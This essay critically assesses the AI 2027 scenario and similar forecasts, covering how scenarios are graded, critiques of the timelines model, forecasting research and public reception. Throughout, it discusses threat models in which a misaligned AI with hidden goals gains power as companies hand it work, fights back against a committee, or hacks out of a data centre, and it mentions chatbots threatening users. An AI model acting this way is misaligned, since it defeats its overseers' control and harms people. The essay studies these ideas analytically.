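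Passing the test isn't enough to show that a policy is good. The group compares the scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand before hiring the builder but which doesn't oblige her to hire him. One reason is that a scenario covers only one future. Suppose a policy raises humanity's chance of survival by 20 percentage points in a tenth of possible futures and lowers it by 5 points in the rest. An author could write an honest and convincing story set in one of the futures where the policy helps, even though the policy lowers the chance of survival by 2.5 points on average.

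The group lists several drawbacks of its own method. Readers can get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which parts its author is sure of. Adding probabilities, as in "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", would make it unpleasant to read. A busy policymaker can scan a list of principles faster than she can read a story. A writer may also become more confident just because she has been concrete, while skipping over parts she still doesn't understand. She may also become too attached to one future, which the group thinks may be the biggest risk. The group recommends footnotes, outside reviewers, and policies that would work in many worlds. It also says scenario scrutiny reduces confusion more than abstract argument does, but gives no evidence for this beyond its own examples.

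The equilibrium question also has a weakness. One reader objected that it fails for leaders like Donald Trump, who he thinks often act on ego or whim. He argued that if the Chinese leader insulted Trump's AI programme on television, American policy would change even though no national interest had. The group says in a footnote that people don't always act in their own interest, and that a story should explain why when they don't. That is reasonable, but a writer can use such an explanation to excuse almost any convenient step, so the equilibrium question constrains writers less than it seems to.

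### Possibility and fictional evidence

A single credible scenario is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. Suppose an engineer claims that a misaligned AI could never take power unless it first escaped from its company's computers. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't need to escape, because the company and then the government give it more and more of their work. If each step is credible given the ones before it, the engineer is wrong, even if the whole story is very unlikely.

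A story proves that its ending is possible only if every step is possible, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the story. A writer can type "the AI builds a working lie detector" as easily as "the AI writes a report", even though the first is much harder to do. When the lie detector came up in the tabletop exercise, Kokotajlo remembers the team thinking "I guess that's probably possible". That is enough for a game, but proving that lie detectors could make a treaty work would require some reason to believe that deception leaves signs a machine can read.

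A scenario can also show that a good outcome is possible, as well as a bad one. If the steps of the slowdown ending are credible, then humans can keep control of a superintelligence, just as the race ending shows that they can lose it. Both outcomes can be possible, and the two endings give no evidence about which is more likely.

Yudkowsky has warned against "generalizing from fictional evidence", which means treating events in a story as though someone had observed them. *The Terminator* isn't evidence that machines will turn on their makers, or that humans would win, because a screenwriter made up both events. Kokotajlo agrees that most fiction is dangerous to learn from, but he thinks *AI 2027* should be a better guide because his team was trying to predict what would happen and did a lot of research. That is a good reason to take the scenario's events more seriously than a film's, but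 the team still chose them. The committee's 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4 reflects what the team expects of such committees, so a reader who already knew their opinion learns nothing more from the count.

One way to tell a discovery from fictional evidence is to state the lesson without the story and see whether it still makes sense. "Companies that fall behind will have more to gain from regulation" does, because the companies' incentives explain it. The story only helped Kokotajlo notice it. "Lie detectors cause coups" is less convincing without the story. A few players in a game behaved that way once, and others might have used the same machine to prevent a coup.

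### A forecasting tournament

If thinking in scenarios teaches people something about the future, it should help them predict it. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, tested this in a competition sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In the first year, which began in September 2011, they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams. Within each of these groups, they randomly assigned people to receive no training, scenario training or probability training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and most were American men.

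The scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change, and not to give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, as Tetlock's experts had done in his scenario exercises. The probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

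The scores cover 85 questions from that year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Mellers and her colleagues used Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Answering 50 percent on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. The table shows simple average scores across the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

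| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training seems to have helped mostly in the first week, when forecasters had the least news to go on, while probability training helped throughout. These raw scores are a rough guide, because people chose which questions to answer. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training beat no training and that probability training beat scenario training. Their test statistics imply that both gaps were small, about 0.2 and 0.14 standard deviations respectively.

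A later analysis of the same tournament, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), found more favorable results for scenario training. It included only people who forecast as individuals and attempted more than 30 questions in the year. The 152 without training had an average score of 0.42, while the 113 with scenario training and the 119 with probability training both averaged 0.38. Each kind of training improved scores by about half a standard deviation, and the two didn't differ significantly. But trained people tended to attempt fewer questions, so the 30-question minimum may have removed more of the less committed people from the trained groups. That would make both kinds of training look more effective than they were.

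Forty-five minutes of scenario training made people slightly better at predicting politics, and at best it did about as well as training in probability. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from imagining futures, because the course also taught people to keep their probabilities consistent and to question their assumptions. Nobody had to write a long story with dates, and the questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, far less than the several years that a takeoff scenario covers. From the second year, the organisers merged the scenario and probability courses, so they never tested scenario training by itself again.

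In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used for each forecast. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts based on comparison with similar past cases were more accurate. Those based on "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", the listed principle closest to imagining a surprise, were not reliably better or worse. Forecasters chose the principles themselves and may have turned to wildcards on the questions they found hardest, so this doesn't show that thinking about surprises is useless.

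In September 2011, during the first year, the organisers asked whether government forces would be in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. A scenario writer might have thought of a fight over illegal fishing, but she could not have known that one would turn deadly that month.

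### Scenarios and overconfidence

Scenarios might also help people by making them less sure of themselves. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, reports two experiments on how scenarios affect people's confidence ranges and two on whether their beliefs stay consistent. A confidence range is one that someone is, say, 90 percent sure contains the true answer. People usually make these ranges too narrow. Schoemaker concluded that scenarios seem to use one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence.

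Suppose a manager is 90 percent sure that oil will cost between $60 and $90 a barrel in ten years. She reads one story in which a war pushes the price to $150 and another in which electric cars push it down to $30. The details make both outcomes feel more likely than they are, so she widens her range to between $40 and $130. The new range is better if her first was much too narrow, although she got there by making a mistake, and worse if her first was already about right. The same effect made the probabilities given by Tetlock's experts add up to more than 100 percent, so it can't be relied on to widen a range by the right amount.

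*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments in which experts judged investments in their own field. Contrary to earlier findings, using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' confidence overall. Instead, their opinion of an investment changed according to how well it did in the scenario they were considering.

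People test AI policies in stories because a policy that fails in a plausible future ought to lose support. But whoever picks the future has a lot of influence over the result. Liability law does badly in *AI 2027*, where a misaligned AI and a close rival leave little time for courts, but it might do well in a story about criminals misusing a chatbot. An official who reads only one of these stories may think it shows how good the law is, when much of the result depends on which danger the author was worried about.

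## How can a scenario be graded if nobody expected all of it to happen?

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT came out, described one possible course of events for each year from 2022 to 2026. The scenario fails in its first year if it is graded only on whether all of it came true, because at least one of its claims about 2022 was plainly wrong. Yet Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

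A useful grade has to distinguish a story with one wrong detail from a story with nothing right, and it should help readers decide how much to trust the parts that haven't happened yet. Grading each story as simply true or false would mark both as false, and we know in advance that any long story would get the same mark. A grader can instead score the claims separately, check whether events happened for the reasons the author gave, or measure how fast the world is moving along the story's path.

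### Scoring the claims one at a time

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked 35 predictions out of the chapters for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and marked each one. (The totals below correct an adding mistake in the published table.)

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

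The share of predictions that were plainly right fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. Kokotajlo's best predictions included 2023 revenue high enough to recoup training costs within about a year, and a largest training run by 2024 of about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. He wrongly predicted that the hype would start to fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. The grader counted seven new chip factories between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

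A hit rate of 54 percent means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The annual State of AI Report got 48 percent of its 69 forecasts fully right between 2018 and 2025, but those forecasts looked only twelve months ahead and may have been easier or harder in other ways. The grader of Kokotajlo's story therefore rated each claim's difficulty from 1, for something generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to go on. Every plainly wrong claim was rated 3 or higher, so Kokotajlo made no clear mistake where experts already agreed.

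The grader then multiplied difficulty by correctness, which was 0, 1 or 2. This favors bold, vague claims, because an ambiguous claim of difficulty 4 scores four points, the same as a plainly correct claim that was expert consensus. The grader also rated difficulty after learning what had happened, and spent about an hour on the whole exercise. It is hard to remember in 2025 how surprising something would have seemed in 2021, and people who followed AI closely back then may have found some of the story fairly obvious.

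Graders can disagree about whether a vaguely worded prediction came true. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring nothing "substantially bigger" than the previous year's models. The grader listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions. Clara Collier, who interviewed him about the story for the magazine Asterisk, counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. Both knew roughly what had happened, but they could still disagree about what "substantially" meant.

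Some of the correct predictions also share a cause. Training costs, the size of the largest training run and company revenue all rose with the same boom in AI investment. Someone who had foreseen only the boom could have got all three right, so a grader who counts them separately credits one insight three times.

### Right about the event, wrong about the cause

A scenario's argument depends on the links between its claims, which a list of separate claims leaves out. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the earlier story with Kokotajlo, who had been right about some events but wrong about what would cause them.

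Kokotajlo correctly expected 2025 to bring AI agents that could use a computer, browse the internet and run for long periods. But he thought companies would build them by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Instead, companies trained their models on maths, coding and web research problems. Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy well, came out in 2022, but it didn't lead to these agents. Kokotajlo also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users. He told Collier he should have done more "napkin math", because processing the images is very expensive and the feature would bring in little extra money.

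Kokotajlo's biggest failure was a causal chain in which AI made propaganda and censorship so effective that, by 2026, political groups retreated to separate versions of the internet. Elon Musk did buy Twitter, and some people moved to rival networks, but Collier pointed out that AI hadn't driven any of this. Kokotajlo agreed that he was probably wrong, but added that AI propaganda might be as powerful as he had predicted without anyone outside the companies and bot farms being able to tell. That may be true, but a grader can't give credit for an effect that nobody has observed.

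Kokotajlo's prediction about chatbots' opinions, which he gives as an example of what scenario writing can teach, also gets a mixed grade. As he predicted, companies first trained chatbots to deny having feelings, and some later tried other personalities. He had expected competition for users to cause that change, but Collier thought Anthropic and xAI had acted out of conviction. Kokotajlo conceded he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

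The weakness of checking causes is that a grader can describe almost any cause broadly enough to make it fit. Kokotajlo says the agents of 2025 did combine game-playing research with language models, "but not in that way", so he got the general idea right but not the story he told. The grader has to decide which of the two to test before looking at what happened.

### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

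Kokotajlo and his co-authors filled *AI 2027* with numbers so that they could grade it later. The AI Futures Project published the first results in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each number, they estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means the world is on schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as in the story.

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, a company reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI was worth that much in October, about six months after publication, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the story's pace.

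Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. But by mid-2025 the best model had scored 74.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, against a prediction of 85 percent.

For two of these predictions, we know what other people expected at about the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which people forecast the year's developments. Like *AI 2027*, they were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88 percent by the end of the year when the real figure was 81. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, so *AI 2027* deserves more credit for its revenue forecast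 than if everyone had expected the growth.

The AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the story's pace. The result depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent.

In the story, the takeoff is about to begin in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin in about December 2027 and end in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

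This method assumes that the real world is following the story's path on a slower clock. It is no use for grading an event that may never happen, and it can mislead when the starting point was wrong. The lowest score in February, 17 percent, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' own software research. One of the graders explained in the comments on Second Thoughts, a blog that had discussed the grading, that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was helping when the story began.

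Suppose the authors thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast at the start and would make it 1.5 times as fast a year later. They then learn that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.33. Measured from their original estimate of 1.3, the multiplier has risen by only 0.03, or 15 percent of the predicted rise. But the true rise, from 1.1 to 1.33, was slightly bigger than predicted. A low score of this kind means that AI is behind schedule, but it may still be improving as fast as the authors expected.

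In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and estimated that real progress was moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, using 75 percent for its own calculations. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the group dropped some old predictions, including its inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. Its largest error this time was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, which it measured with a survey that showed no change. The group now wonders whether it should have chosen a better measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year ago. It may be right, but forecasters can make almost any prediction look correct if they change the measure after seeing the result.

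Writing down the rules in advance makes this harder. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for an earlier essay of the same name, which predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. No outsider seems to have graded *AI 2027* as thoroughly as its own authors have.

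### Three events from the story's 2026

In the story's chapter on early 2026, called "Coding Automation", AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. The AI Futures Project calls this chapter "very on-point", and AI companies have come to rely on coding agents. But the size of the speedup, the number that matters most for the story's takeoff, is one of the hardest to grade. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with early-2025 tools in which programmers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that it made them four times as fast, and Kokotajlo's guess is about two. All these figures are for programming or software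 tasks, and faster programming speeds up research by less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", has mostly not happened. In the story, the Chinese leader nationalises AI research, merges the best researchers into one collective and sends more than 80 percent of new chips to a guarded zone at a nuclear power plant. The AI Futures Project says it would probably have heard about something like this by now. The chapter also puts China's best models about six months behind America's, and the group's evidence suggests a gap of about seven months. A grader could count one claim right and one wrong, but the concentration of effort matters far more to the plot because it helps make China a dangerous rival.

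By mid-2026, OpenBrain is also secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The group doubts that the real companies meet that security rating, because Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against their own AI agents. The rating's definition doesn't mention that threat, and the companies might rate higher if judged only on whether someone could steal a model.

The chapter on late 2026 has the stock market rising 30 percent over the year and 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington. Both claims will be easy to check at the end of December, but neither will show much about whether AI is about to automate research.

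### What the authors believed about dates

The authors clarified the gap between their modal year and their medians in a November 2025 note, but the gap had existed from the beginning. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives their medians for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of the early entries are reconstructed from other forecasts.

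| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

While Lifland and Kokotajlo were working on *AI 2027*, their forecasts moved towards each other, Lifland's by seven years and Kokotajlo's by one. Afterwards, both moved later. Several newspapers exaggerated this change by comparing the old modal year with a new median, or by attributing Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. Lifland told AXRP that their most likely years had moved to around 2028 or 2029, a smaller shift than in their medians, and that Kokotajlo still gave about a 20 percent chance to the end of 2027.

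In August 2026 the group reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. It had estimated when coding would be fully automated by separately extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can do, the speedup it gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, as did grading *AI 2027*. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and ran them through one model, and they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three independent teams had made the estimates.

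The group also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That makes them harder to grade, because if governments slow AI down and the predicted date passes, the forecast could still have been right about what would have happened without the slowdown.

### Titotal's critique of the timelines model

The most detailed criticism of the dates is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), written by a computational physicist under a pseudonym. It examines the code behind the forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. One of the forecast's two methods extrapolates AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. The model started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

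The authors gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On the exponential one, every doubling takes 4.5 months. On the "superexponential" one, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

Ten doublings take 45 months on the first curve and 29 on the second, while thirty take 135 and 43. On the second curve, even an infinite number of doublings takes 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029 whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in mid-2026.

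Titotal accepted that a curve like this could be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but thought it needed strong evidence. The 10 percent figure greatly affects the result, and the original model included no uncertainty about it. One of the arguments for the curve also relied on evidence that counted against it. The argument was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, which suggested that progress was accelerating. But shrinking release delays make progress measured by release dates look faster than it really is. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

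He still defends some acceleration. He told AXRP that if AI eventually beats the best humans at tasks of any length, its time horizon will be infinite, and an ordinary exponential curve never reaches infinity. This argument supports an upward bend in the curve at some point, but doesn't show that it will come this decade. Lifland calls the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape one of the method's biggest limitations. The group's newer model gives 90 percent weight to superexponential growth but allows a wide range of rates. By July 2025, corrections to the old model and METR's trial had moved his median forecast for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033.

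The mistakes affected the grading too. One graph the authors had shared showed the wrong curve. Measured against that curve, AI's time horizon in February 2026 was behind schedule, growing at 0.66 times the predicted pace. Measured against a corrected one, it was slightly ahead, at 1.04 times.

Lifland said on AXRP that titotal was right about some of the model's problems but too dismissive of such work. He and his co-authors considered theirs the least bad timelines model available, and thought publishing it let others find its flaws, as titotal had. Other commentators were similarly divided. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the model's code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but objects that titotal sometimes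 demanded too close a match with past data.

A flawed model can be worse than none if its apparent precision makes people more confident than they should be. Titotal suspected that *AI 2027* spread widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. Readers who believed the date because of the simulations should have become less confident in it after learning of the errors. But the model only concerns when AI will be able to automate coding, not whether a committee would keep using a misaligned AI or whether writing the story helped anyone notice a problem they had missed. Someone could discard the model, move the plot to 2035 and still find the story useful for thinking about those questions.

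Even a correct model wouldn't have shown that the story format works. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he suspected the model had mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

### How much do early successes say about the ending?

Collier told Kokotajlo that his record with *What 2026 looks like* made her nervous about *AI 2027*, and asked how much that record should make her trust him. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier story but describes more technological changes, including new architectures and AI that automates its own development.

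Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the world is "fast", meaning that AI will automate AI research within a few years, and a 70 percent chance that it is "slow". She picks ten claims from a story's first two years. Each claim has an 80 percent chance of coming true in a fast world. The chance is still 60 percent in a slow world, because many of the claims predict only that existing trends will continue. Eight of the ten come true.

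If the claims are independent, that result is about 2.5 times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one, because (0.8/0.6)^8 × (0.2/0.4)^2 ≈ 2.5. Her probability of a fast world should rise from 30 to about 52 percent. If the claims come in pairs that always succeed or fail together, she has only five independent observations, four of them successes. The result is then only about 1.6 times as likely in a fast world, and her probability should rise to about 40 percent.

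The story ends with an AI takeover. Suppose she thinks this has a 25 percent chance in a fast world and, for simplicity, no chance in a slow one. Before the first two years, she gave the takeover a 7.5 percent chance. Afterwards, she should give it about 13 percent if the claims were independent, and 10 percent if they came in pairs. Her estimate rose only because a fast world now looks more likely. The 25 percent hasn't changed, because revenue, benchmark scores and computing power aren't evidence about whether a superhuman AI would have goals of its own or whether its developers would notice.

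The arithmetic also shows which early claims are worth grading. A claim that is equally likely in both worlds is not evidence for either, even if it proves correct. *AI 2027* includes several paragraphs on how companies train models to follow a written specification, but its authors noted in their February grading that all of this was already true when they published it.

Evidence about the later steps would have to come from how the AI systems themselves behave. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the authors could grade benchmarks and revenue strictly, but nobody yet had a comparable measure of whether a model was aligned. The story's few early claims about misbehaviour are still hard to settle. The authors predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened users or told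 one to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself MechaHitler. The prediction excluded behaviour that users had encouraged, and the authors couldn't decide whether the Grok incident counted, because users had prompted only some of it.

A scenario's predictions about the speed of AI progress could all come true while the takeover at its end became less likely. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI systems were doing most AI research, and researchers had developed reliable tests for hidden goals and found no such goals in these systems. The predictions about speed, which most people doubted, would have been correct, but a reader would still have good reason to lower her estimate of the chance of takeover.

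## Do scenario stories inform their readers or mislead them?

Scott Alexander pointed to the research supplements for *AI 2027* when he listed his takeaways on Astral Codex Ten, because many people seemed to have missed them. Those people read the story without the models behind it, and many probably won't see how the authors graded it either. Their beliefs about AI now depend mostly on how the story itself affected them.

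A story can show how dangers make each other worse, which may be harder to see in a list with separate entries for spies, arms races and misaligned AI. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 tightens the race, which makes the committee afraid to stop and investigate its own AI. Lifland told AXRP that people who got into AI safety through the scenario probably understand the threat more clearly than if they had come to it another way. That is only his impression, but research on stories gives some reason to believe it.

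### Persuading and explaining

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied how stories change beliefs. "Transportation" is their word for being absorbed in a story, which they measured with questions about readers' attention, emotions and mental images. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. In four experiments with about 700 people in total, readers who were more absorbed tended to hold beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. More absorbed readers also found fewer false notes in the text.

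Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined many such experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis. People given a story tended to hold beliefs that matched it, with a correlation of 0.17 across 37 studies of 7,376 people. The correlation for attitudes was 0.19. A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about a third of a standard deviation, so the average person who read the story would agree with it more than about 63 percent of those who hadn't.

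Other meta-analyses found smaller effects or none. Fuyuan Shen, Vivian Sheer and Ruobing Li (2015) found a correlation of only 0.063 across 25 studies of health messages, and no significant effect for printed stories. Simon Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. *AI 2027* is a long text about an unfamiliar subject, so none of these results applies to it directly. But they give no reason to think a story will change beliefs much more than a good argument would.

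Stories have a clearer advantage when the aim is to explain something. In a meta-analysis covering more than 33,000 people, Raymond Mar and colleagues (2021) found that people understood and remembered stories better than essays, by about half a standard deviation.

Understanding a story is different from being persuaded by it. One reader might be able to explain exactly why the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 and still think such a vote unlikely. Another might finish the story terrified of AI but unable to say why the theft mattered. Persuasion makes a reader's beliefs more accurate only if the story is right, and experimenters can also use stories to make people believe false things.

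### Who read *AI 2027*, and what they took from it

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland said the reaction was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

The scenario's most powerful known reader is Vice President Vance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #117* quotes a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in which Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In the same interview he called the pace of change relatively slow and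 predicted that AI would let truck drivers get more sleep and earn higher wages.

This was better than Mowshowitz had expected, because Vance seemed open to a pause if China joined it. But American officials had worried about competition with China for years before *AI 2027*, and Vance hadn't adopted its view of how fast AI would change the economy. The interview shows that Vance read *AI 2027*, but not that it changed his mind.

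President Ronald Reagan had reacted similarly to a frightening story in October 1983, when he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. He took the film as support for a policy he already had.

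Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, takes scenarios like *AI 2027* seriously, according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. The host added that the standard tools of foreign policy are of little use in such cases.

Many readers focused on the year 2027. Lifland told AXRP that this happened more than the team had expected, partly because of the title. Some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median forecast. When the team published later dates, Marcus responded with *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. According to him, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". The team had chosen the title *AI 2027* with the help of a survey. Kokotajlo's third choice was *What Superintelligence Looks Like*,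 and he now thinks it would have been better.

Lifland still believes that many readers changed their minds in the right direction, because they learned that AI "could happen quickly". That was the authors' point, but a reader who remembers only that AI will take over in 2027 believes something the authors thought unlikely.

### Did the details help critics?

A story that commits to particular events should be easier to argue with, and the AI Futures Project's round-up of responses gives several examples. In one, the analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could add 15 to 17 percent or more to the cost of an advanced data centre. The group replied that the computing power behind the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17 percent rise in costs would cancel about six weeks of growth on the same budget, so Azhar's objection was correct but didn't matter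 much.

Steve Newman, who writes about AI at Second Thoughts, criticised the supplement on takeoff speed, which estimates that superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without AI's help but only about a year with it. Newman argued that a speedup this large is possible only if almost every part of the research speeds up. If AI couldn't speed up 5 percent of the work, that part alone would take five years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that an AI better than the best humans at everything would leave no tasks that only humans could do. He thought the real question was whether researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments. That question is much narrower than whether the scenario is plausible, and people can look for evidence on it.

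Wei Dai, a well-known commentator on LessWrong, objected that in the slowdown ending, Agent-4 would probably know that humans had caught it, yet it lets the committee lock its shared memory without fighting back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had already considered it and kept the scene, partly because the committee might act before Agent-4 found out.

Others bet money. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would become a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit will pay the group $800 if, by April 2028, *AI 2027* has proved as accurate as *What 2026 Looks Like*, and will receive $100 if it hasn't. At those odds, he expects to profit only if he gives the scenario less than an 11 percent chance of being that accurate.

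But most of these critics already wrote about AI, and the group chose which responses to feature. A newcomer might find the story much harder to question, especially if it absorbs her, since the absorbed readers in Green and Brock's research noticed fewer false notes. Harms raises many objections in an essay for MIRI, but still told lots of people to read the scenario and was "very glad it exists".

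The authors had also hoped that readers would write rival stories, but Kokotajlo thought most of the 15 or so contest entries were poor. In one, life is normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. The round-up includes one alternative scenario, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline* by a writer called Yitzi, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Lifland was disappointed that so much attention had produced so few good rival stories. Kokotajlo had said in *forecasts vs. fiction* that a whole tree of scenarios would cure the illusion of certainty that a single one can create, but without strong rivals, most readers still have only one scenario.

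### Does the story hide human choices?

Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, thinks *AI 2027* makes people feel that the future happens to them. Soon after the scenario came out, she wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She discussed this with Jessica Dai in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast episode for the technology publication Reboot.

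Huang objects that the story rarely shows people making decisions. In the story, companies replace workers with AI because the AI is good enough, although in reality a manager has to decide to do it. OpenBrain's safety researchers let copies of an AI do their research without enough checks, although they are the people most afraid that it might be misaligned. When people do make a choice, it is a committee vote that decides between human extinction and a wonderful future, and two people could have reversed it. Huang finds this bleak for anyone who hopes to have some influence. She works in the field and found nothing in the story to help her decide what to do. A friend of hers in AI safety found it depressing.

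*AI 2027* reminded Dai of high school debating, where one team would argue that failing to pass a law would lead step by step to human extinction, and the other that passing it would. Both teams had research to support every step, but that was not enough to make either story true. Dai says the experience makes it hard for her to take *AI 2027* seriously.

According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the group would publish recommendations later, and that these would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. His rule of thumb was also that there are "no adults in the room", so he preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to fix things quietly. Huang thought the group could have waited and published the warning and advice together. *AI 2040* came out 15 months after *AI 2027*.

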